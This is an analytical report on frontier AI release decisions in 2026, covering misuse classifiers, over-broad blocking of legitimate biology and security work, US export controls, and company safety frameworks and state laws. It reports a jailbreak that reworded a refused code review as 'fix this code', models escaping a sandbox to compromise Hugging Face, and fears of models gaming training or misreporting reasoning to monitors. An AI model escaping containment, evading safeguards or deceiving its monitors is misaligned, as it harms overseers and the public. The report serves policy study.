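### Releasing now or waiting

A false positive harms a user much less when the alternative is no release at all. When Fable 5's broad classifier sent a biologist's question to Opus 4.8, the biologist lost the answer that Fable 5 would have given without the classifier. But if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, the biologist would have been using Opus 4.8 anyway, so compared with waiting, the classifier did little more than interrupt them.

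Suppose that the requests a classifier lets through each day are worth $v$ more to users than a weaker model's answers would have been. Attackers make $a$ harmful requests a day, a share $m$ of them get past the safeguards, and each of those does $H$ more harm than it would have done with the weaker model. Releasing is better than waiting when

$$v > a\,m\,H$$

Wrong blocks don't appear as a cost here. They only keep $v$ from being larger.

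Nobody knows these numbers, but an invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose people start a million sessions a day, 95% have no fallback, and Fable 5 saves one minute in each of those. A delay of 59 days, the time between Fable 5's launch and the revision of its biology classifier, would waste about 107 years of people's time. An attack that killed a million people with 40 years left to live would take away 40 million years of life. On these figures, releasing is better only if it adds less than about a 1 in 375,000 chance of such an attack over the 59 days. If Fable 5 saved ten minutes per session, the limit would be about 1 in 37,500. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as "low", which could describe a chance well above or well below either figure.

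Waiting for a more precise classifier raises $v$ in the inequality, because more people get the better answer, but it doesn't necessarily lower $m$. A broad classifier probably misses less than a narrow one. A developer worried that dangerous requests will get through should wait for a classifier that is harder to get past, and a drop in false positives is weak evidence of that.

Waiting for precision might also never end, because dual-use requests can look the same whoever sends them.

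The better argument for waiting is that some mistakes can't be undone. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours but can't take back an answer an attacker has already saved.

### Vetted partners, or no classifier

Releasing a model only to vetted partners gives defenders a head start in finding and repairing flaws before attackers have a comparable model. This advantage shrinks as rivals catch up, so restricted release works better as a temporary measure than a permanent one.

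Restricting access before a general release also suits cybersecurity better than biology. A software company that fixes a flaw can send the fix to customers within days, but a laboratory that learns of a dangerous virus can't make the population immune that quickly. In biology, a few months of restricted access may mostly benefit the partners' research, without making a later general release much safer.

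The fourth option still leaves refusal training, monitoring and account bans in place. When Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with Fable 5, it noted that Opus 4.6 had no classifier that blocked hacking requests. Yet the model was good enough at security work to find the crashes in the Firefox browser that Anthropic now uses to test newer models. A model can be good at hacking and still add little to what attackers can do, if they have other tools that do the same job. The developer has to check this again for every model, because a small improvement in ability can make an attack practical.

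### Fable 5 from April to June

Anthropic chose the third option in April 2026, when it restricted Mythos Preview to organisations that defend important software. It said it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. Another obstacle was that Mythos Preview was very expensive to run. Fable 5 cost customers less than half as much.

By 9 June, Anthropic considered its safeguards robust enough for general release. It said they were so broad because its priority was to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

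For biology, Anthropic pointed to a test with viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the viruses' outer shells, although Anthropic hadn't trained its models for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

The announcement also described the benefits of such models for medicine. For example, Anthropic's protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Fable 5's users couldn't have done the same work, so this benefit supports trusted access but not releasing Fable 5 in June with biology blocked.

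Anthropic published the share of sessions with a fallback and several results on jailbreaks for hacking. The announcement didn't include the share of dangerous biology requests that the new classifier missed. Outsiders could therefore roughly judge how much the classifier disrupted users' work, but they had no way to estimate $m$ for biology, where a miss could do the most damage.

### The export controls

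On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a government order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The order barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

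The letter gave no details of the security concern, which Anthropic traced to the Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The security expert Kate Moussouris described what the researchers did, in an account quoted by Willison (2026), in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. They collected open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

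Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. A script that tests a repair has to try the attack the repair is supposed to stop, so a classifier probably couldn't block the attack and still allow the test.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It wrote that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". That is right if the standard allows no jailbreaks, since testers have found ways past every leading system. It would not follow if the standard depended on how much harm a jailbreak enables, but the government's letter did not set out a standard. Anthropic does support giving the government legal power to block unsafe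 releases, through a transparent process based on technical facts.

On 26 June, the government let some vetted US organisations return to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, with an extra classifier aimed at the Amazon technique.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had sent the letter. If the center's researchers thought the old safeguards were that strong, the case for taking the model away from everyone for 18 days looks weak, though the government may have had information it didn't share.

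Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false positives that the added classifier caused in routine coding, so nobody outside the company can compare what programmers lost with what the classifier prevented. By Anthropic's account, the classifier prevented help that was freely available from many other models.

### The August revision and later versions

On 7 August, Anthropic explained the biology decision again, adding that holding Fable 5 back until its safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by an estimated "weeks or months". To narrow the classifier, staff rewrote its rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained it on new data.

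The revision arrived about two months after launch, which fits the estimate. If Anthropic had delayed the model, the revision might have taken longer, because the company would have had no complaints from real users to learn from. But it also spent part of those two months dealing with the export controls.

Anthropic reported an 85% cut in biology fallbacks and said the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. The announcement doesn't say how often it misses them. The old classifier blocked nearly everything in biology, so it can't have missed much that attackers asked for openly. The new one might miss the same amount or noticeably more. Publishing miss rates for both classifiers would have shown which, although Anthropic would have had to describe the test without telling attackers what to try.

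Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. Anthropic relaxed the rule on looking for flaws in source code but gave the hacking classifiers a wider safety margin, because the model was better at hacking than Fable 5. For biology, Anthropic kept Fable 5's safeguards. It judged that without them, the new model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

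This time Anthropic published the share of harmful hacking examples that its classifiers caught, and Fable 5.1 got a perfect score. The result rules out large gaps in what the classifier had learned. But a perfect score doesn't show whether a slightly narrower classifier would have done just as well, or how this one handles attacks unlike those in the test.

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still said the company could offer Fable 5.2 to all users because of its strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic has kept its promise to narrow the classifiers, but five months after the first launch, biologists and security professionals who need the blocked abilities still have to apply for access.

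### Astra's delay

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra, but released it before its safeguards were precise. In August it slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under its safety framework. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page file.

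OpenAI also had a reason to delay that misuse classifiers don't address. In July, models it was testing escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

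OpenAI used the delay to train Astra to refuse more hacking requests, give its monitors more context on high-risk users, and add the monitor for unauthorised actions. The safeguards still blocked some legitimate requests. OpenAI expected them to "create more friction than we ultimately intend" and promised to recalibrate them after launch. The announcement gave no estimate of how much legitimate work they would stop.

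Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme on 3 September, with paying users and outside developers due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and acknowledged that this would also stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

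OpenAI and Anthropic made similar release decisions, although they appeared to disagree in August about waiting. Both shipped safeguards that they knew were too broad and reserved the strongest hacking abilities for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with a 186-page report in which Anthropic had argued, four days earlier, that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. But Anthropic had also made the public wait, for about two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, in what it called a restricted release.

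Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars rather than delay release for a fixed period. This is a better rule, provided the developer states the bar before knowing whether the model will meet it.

### Blocking what weaker models will answer

Many users object that when Fable 5 refuses something a weaker model will do, the block wastes their time and prevents nothing. The Amazon case is the best example, since an attacker blocked by Fable 5 could have gotten the same demonstration from another chatbot, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5.

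This objection applies more to some tasks than others. Anthropic tested models without safeguards on about 830 entry points in open-source software, asking them to find a flaw and build an attack from it. Opus 5 found at least a crash in 79.4% of trials, and the stronger Mythos 5 did so in 80.0%. But Opus 5 took full control of the program on only 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 17 for Mythos 5.1.

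The stronger model added almost nothing to finding flaws of this kind, and blocking that work would mostly have hindered defenders, but the model helped a lot with turning flaws into working attacks. The rules have moved towards treating these two tasks differently. In July, Anthropic classed flaws that other models can find as low risk, and with Fable 5.1 it let everyone look for flaws in source code. It still blocks searching for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code.

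Anthropic answers the objection by pointing to its safety margin, which it accepts will block many harmless requests. A weaker model's willingness to answer the same request doesn't refute this, because the request is blocked to help stop similar but more dangerous ones.

The reply depends on how many extra dangerous answers a wide margin stops for each extra harmless request it blocks. A tester could measure this by running the same attacks against a classifier with a narrow margin and one with a wide margin. A good ratio would justify the wide margin. Anthropic has explained the margin with diagrams rather than a measurement like this, so users have to trust that the margin helps.

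Judging every block by what other models will do has a different problem. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, either of which would help an attacker. If only one adds a classifier, the attacker uses the other company's model. Each company can truthfully say that its own classifier would prevent nothing, but if both added one, neither model would help the attacker. A developer at the frontier, as Fable 5's was in June, has less excuse for this argument because no other available model can match its own on the hardest tasks.

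### Competition, revenue, staff and government

Companies' release decisions depend partly on their rivals. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Even sincere fear can lead to a bad result, because each company can regard the others as the irresponsible ones.

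Some evidence suggests that blocks lose business. Joseph Perla's company, TrustedRouter, directs customers' requests to different AI models. He said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. This is one founder's account, and his company benefits when customers spread their work over several models.

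Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 September, Anthropic advertised fewer interventions in Fable 5.1, while OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt legitimate work. Axios's *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described companies trying to reassure investors about growth and governments about risk. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

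Companies hear much more from customers about false positives than about misses. A programmer whose work is blocked complains the same day, but the victim of an attack will probably never know which model the attacker used. A company that adjusts its classifiers in response to complaints could therefore narrow them too far without noticing. This is a reason for developers to publish miss rates whenever they announce fewer blocks, though it doesn't show that Anthropic narrowed its classifiers too far in August or September.

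Staffing affects how long a delay has to be. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. A precise biology classifier would have taken "weeks or months" partly because of when the company assigned people to build it. If it had moved them in the winter, it might have had a narrower classifier by June. However, new staff take time to become useful, and the company may not have known how capable the model would be.

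Government pressure was less predictable. Besides recalling Fable 5, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). In the same article, Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, warned that companies might game any benchmarks the rules relied on.

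After the recall, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to both its models and their safeguards. Testing them together before launch should catch a problem like the one in the Amazon report while it is still easy to fix. But if officials react to every bypass, however minor, developers will widen their safety margins to protect themselves, and more of users' legitimate requests will be blocked.

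### Models that employees think are too dangerous to release

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the next models could be released as Fable 5 was. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

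The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a small fraction of several thousand staff, but they described a danger that a better biology or hacking filter wouldn't remove. They feared that a model might cheat to get a higher score in training, or write a false account of its reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring it. A misuse classifier looks for harmful requests from users, and in these cases the user may not have made one.

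Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and cited a delay in training a recent model to allow more security work. Neither spokesperson said what result would make their company wait.

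One proposal in the debate was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Anthropic already uses some models this way. In August, it disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work. The company had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

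Keeping a model internal stops strangers from misusing it, but as the spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing, and OpenAI had turned off, for the test, the production safeguards that customers' requests pass through. OpenAI later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

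## What safety frameworks and laws require

Anthropic and OpenAI use safety frameworks they wrote themselves to decide whether to release a model. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it. Few of these rules mention classifiers. Most require developers to reduce the risk of a catastrophe to an acceptable level but let them choose the safeguards.

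### Anthropic's promise of a classifier

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, contains the clearest commitment to use classifiers. The commitment applies once a model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", as well as exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties and security controls.

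This promise sets a low minimum, because Anthropic could weaken its current classifiers a good deal and still keep it. In tests Anthropic published in January 2026, bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks in a rebuilt version of that first design and none in the two newest designs.

A higher threshold, for new weapons, applies if a well-funded team could use a model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists, and so develop a weapon with consequences at least as bad as Covid-19's. Anthropic then promises equally strong protections over "an expanded set of potential use cases". A broad biology classifier like Fable 5's fits that description. But Anthropic judged in September that Fable 5.1 couldn't replace those specialists, so the policy apparently didn't require Anthropic to block as much biology as it did.

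The policy has no threshold for hacking. Its two remaining thresholds cover models that might sabotage the work people rely on them for and models that automate research. The policy therefore did not require the hacking classifiers that Anthropic added to Fable 5, which caused the dispute over the Amazon report. Checking Anthropic's compliance with the policy alone would not show whether those classifiers were good enough or too strict.

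Anthropic presents its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, which has to cover how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets no numerical limit. It recommends that every developer present a "strong argument" that its model won't make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably get past the safeguards. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons, but doesn't guarantee it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and any release that depends on it.

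Anthropic can loosen safeguards after launch. If it departs from what it described in a Risk Report, it must report noteworthy changes, usually in the next Risk Report, and "make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. This rule covers changes like the narrower biology classifier of August 2026. It doesn't require Anthropic to publish a miss rate with the change, and the next report could be months away.

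### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's written commitments were stricter in its first policy, from 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do whatever its competitors did from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it didn't commit to following alone.

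Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most capable models. But any company can make this argument, and it depends on a prediction about rivals that nobody can check in advance. Anthropic wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen".

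Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such a model have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a model that can't automate AI research, however good it is at biology or hacking. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

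### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers hacking under cybersecurity, one of the three kinds of capability it tracks. The other two are biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. The framework focuses on "severe harm", by which OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

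A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm. In biology, that means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. A model is Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by enabling an expert to develop a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that is High in biology or cybersecurity. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development.

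OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is set relative to a world with only the AI models of 2023. The fixed year matters because if developers compared each new model with the latest chatbots, every release would look like a small step, and models might never cross the threshold. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks has this weakness, because a jailbreak's score falls as attackers' other tools improve.

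A release decision goes through four stages:

1. Staff test the model's full ability, using a version that almost never refuses, and write a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.
3. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the risk that remains.
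4. The group recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision, which the board can reverse.

OpenAI can make three kinds of argument that misuse is under control: that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch misusers before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Its examples of monitoring include models that detect and block harmful requests. OpenAI calls its examples illustrative, so a Safeguards Report could in principle rely on refusal training and vetted access, without a blocking classifier.

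The examples of evidence are more useful than the list of safeguards. They include how much effort testers need to find a jailbreak, how long OpenAI takes to fix a new one, and how many accounts a tester can open undetected. These figures would show whether slowing attackers down gives a company enough time to stop them.

False positives get little attention in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI lists a monitor's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) as possible evidence about safeguards, and says the advisory group should try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The framework doesn't limit how much legitimate work the safeguards may block.

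The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets no level of assurance. This is largely right, since OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but its own executives decide what is sufficient. A fixed number would be easier to check, but it could reward a developer for choosing an easy test. Anthropic used to set out specific controls for future models, but stopped because it found such lists too rigid.

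### Google and the other developers

Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. It sets "critical capability levels" for misuse in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The same update added "tracked capability levels", which cover significant risks at a lower level of ability (Google DeepMind, 2025).

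Google may release a model that reaches one of these misuse levels only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often related harms have happened, and what other public models can do. For a critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, an internal governance body must approve the safety case before broad deployment.

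Google requires these safeguards against misuse only for external releases. It could keep using a model internally without them even after the model reached the hacking threshold, although it has separate rules for high-risk internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automated research or misalignment. This gap matters because models can cause harm before release, as happened in July when OpenAI models in internal testing broke into Hugging Face.

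*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, calls the update an improvement but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on Google's own judgement. Google has since shown more of that judgement with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, which it at first withheld from the public, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September. Google's subsequent safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), assesses the model against the framework's levels and covers safeguards that act while the model is answering, account enforcement and trusted access.

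Many other developers have frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve, including those of Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Meta's 2025 framework required the company to stop developing any model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if Meta couldn't reduce the risk, and to withhold any model that would significantly help cause one. Microsoft's 2025 framework required the company to reduce any high or critical risk to medium before release, and left the release decision to executives.

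xAI's framework of August 2025 was unusual in setting a number. Its model was supposed to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The value of such a limit depends on which queries the company tests, because a model that refuses plain requests may still be as easy to jailbreak as FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 to be in 2026.

The three most detailed frameworks compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
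|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Misuse covered | Chemical and biological weapons | Biology and chemistry; hacking | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation |
| Classifier | Promised | Given as an example | Developer chooses safeguards that make the risk acceptable |
| Main evidence | Risk Report | Safeguards Report | Safety case for critical levels |
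| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate | Internal governance body |
| False positives | No measurement required | Precision is possible evidence | Safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation" |
| Loosening safeguards | Report noteworthy changes and try not to raise risk significantly | Allowed if a rival's are weaker, on conditions | Rivals' safeguards count in judging risk |

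### When a rival has weaker safeguards

All three frameworks let a company take into account that a rival has released an equally dangerous model with less protection.

OpenAI sets the most conditions for loosening its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, find that looser safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't prevent one, because OpenAI could loosen its safeguards until they were only slightly more protective than the rival's.

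If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. When the industry's overall risk is high, Anthropic must also explain what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Google counts other models as one factor in assessing the risk of a release. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the risk added by its own release "is likely low". If every company reasoned this way, perhaps none would add a classifier.

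### Guidance on testing safeguards

Company frameworks leave a lot of room for judgement about what counts as good evidence, and public bodies have tried to provide more guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must achieve, describe them, collect evidence that they work, plan how to keep testing after release, and then justify why these steps are enough. This order is useful because a developer that sets its requirement before testing can't easily lower it to match the results.

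Google cites technical reports from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as background to its framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. This guidance is voluntary and general. It helps a company organise its work but doesn't specify how many jailbreaks or wrongly blocked requests are too many.

### What the laws require

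California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Before the law, a company that broke its own framework risked mainly its reputation, but now it can also be fined.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the New York law will cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million and impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

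The duty to report incidents is separate from the duty to follow a framework. SB 53 generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives it 72 hours. These laws don't target incidents in which a classifier wrongly blocks legitimate users, such as a hospital's security team.

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Its voluntary code of practice describes how to do so. According to CIO Dive, the code involves technical documentation for EU officials to review. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, but developers can choose others that suit their model and how they release it. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the code, with placeholders for developers to fill in, so a company could complete the document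 and still set weak standards.

California's law doesn't require a classifier either. It lets developers choose the safeguards in their own frameworks, so a company's obligations depend largely on what it promised. A developer that promises a classifier, as Anthropic does for weapons, takes on a more specific duty than one that promises to keep risk acceptable, so companies have a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

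OpenAI and Anthropic both keep the documents they use to comply with these laws separate from their main policies. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, designated it as its framework under SB 53, and also uses it as the public summary of its framework for the EU code. The document covers incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. In it, OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The document lists classifiers only as one of several tools for monitoring models after launch.

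But the legal document omits the instruction to halt development, even though its highest levels for biology and hacking use nearly the same definitions as OpenAI's Critical levels. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation, with practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". If so, a company could break one of its most demanding promises without breaking the California law.

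The federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation and improvised orders. The executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns companies voluntarily sharing new models with the government before release, and doesn't require any safeguards. Ten days later, the government used export controls to shut down Fable 5 without publishing a standard that the model's classifiers had to meet.

### Astra and the instruction to halt

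GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's rules for a Critical model. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, it had no such standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, while other work continued.

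OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the new requirements eleven days later. Code written by models had to run in stronger isolation, and classifiers had to check the model's internal activity at every token when it used tools. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false positive. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Anthropic put the figure at roughly 1% for its newest misuse classifier, which does a much simpler job.

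By the time OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it had restarted a large training run for future versions.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that it followed the framework. The instruction applies only until the company has specified adequate controls, and OpenAI held back work that didn't meet them. It also delayed an important product at considerable cost, and that delay is better evidence of commitment than a policy document.

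However, some development continued in August while OpenAI was still working out its requirements. OpenAI hadn't formally rated Astra Critical by then, but its legal framework describes treating models as over a threshold when the company couldn't rule that out. Under that approach, the halt should have started on 7 August. OpenAI also announced its new standards in blog posts, and on 18 August it was still promising to revise the framework itself.

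The instruction therefore constrained OpenAI less than it appears to. The company could end the halt by writing a standard, and nobody outside it had to agree that the standard was high enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and was still writing the rules. By November, it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

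### Disputes over compliance

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that the company's own framework required. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also carry out long tasks without human direction, and it judged that this one couldn't. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

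The text gives each side some support. In the *Preparedness Framework*, the requirement for High cybersecurity models applies to "large-scale internal deployment" and has no condition about autonomy, but the accompanying risk description refers to hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A regulator or court could settle such a question under SB 53, but would have to interpret wording written by OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the looser reading.

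A second dispute concerned whether OpenAI still had a team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team, which OpenAI denied. Even if the report was right, it wouldn't by itself show a breach of the framework, because the framework gives its main duties to the Safety Advisory Group and company leadership. Losing the team would still matter, because the Safety Advisory Group depends on the quality of the evidence it receives.

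In October 2024, Anthropic reported minor lapses in following its own policy. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The delay was trivial, but weak testing is more serious because it can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not assess whether its decisions were right.

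### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside review of the decisions themselves is more informative, and METR published one in October 2026. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) was low. It didn't assess the company's classifiers for biology or hacking.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, rather than because of their safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

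Anthropic's policy allows the case for safety to "rely heavily on capability limitations" when the risk first becomes plausible. It calls for stronger evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out, such as monitoring and tests of whether models tend to deceive. An argument from limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable, so Anthropic can't reuse METR's agreement for its next release.

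METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may still have good reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model past the automated-research threshold, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Anthropic hasn't published how often its narrower biology classifier misses dangerous requests. A similar review could check those figures privately and report whether the public account of them is fair.

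## Open-weight models and separately published classifiers

Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology classifier two months after launch because customers reach the model only through Anthropic's safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without the classifier. The developer can't see these users' conversations, notice repeated jailbreak attempts or ban an account. It can publish a better classifier, but users don't have to install it.

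UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans all "require control over access to the model". Refusal training comes with the weights, but people who have them can often remove it easily.

Open-weight models are attractive partly because the developer loses control of them after release. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and the developer can't later change or withdraw a model that the hospital depends on.

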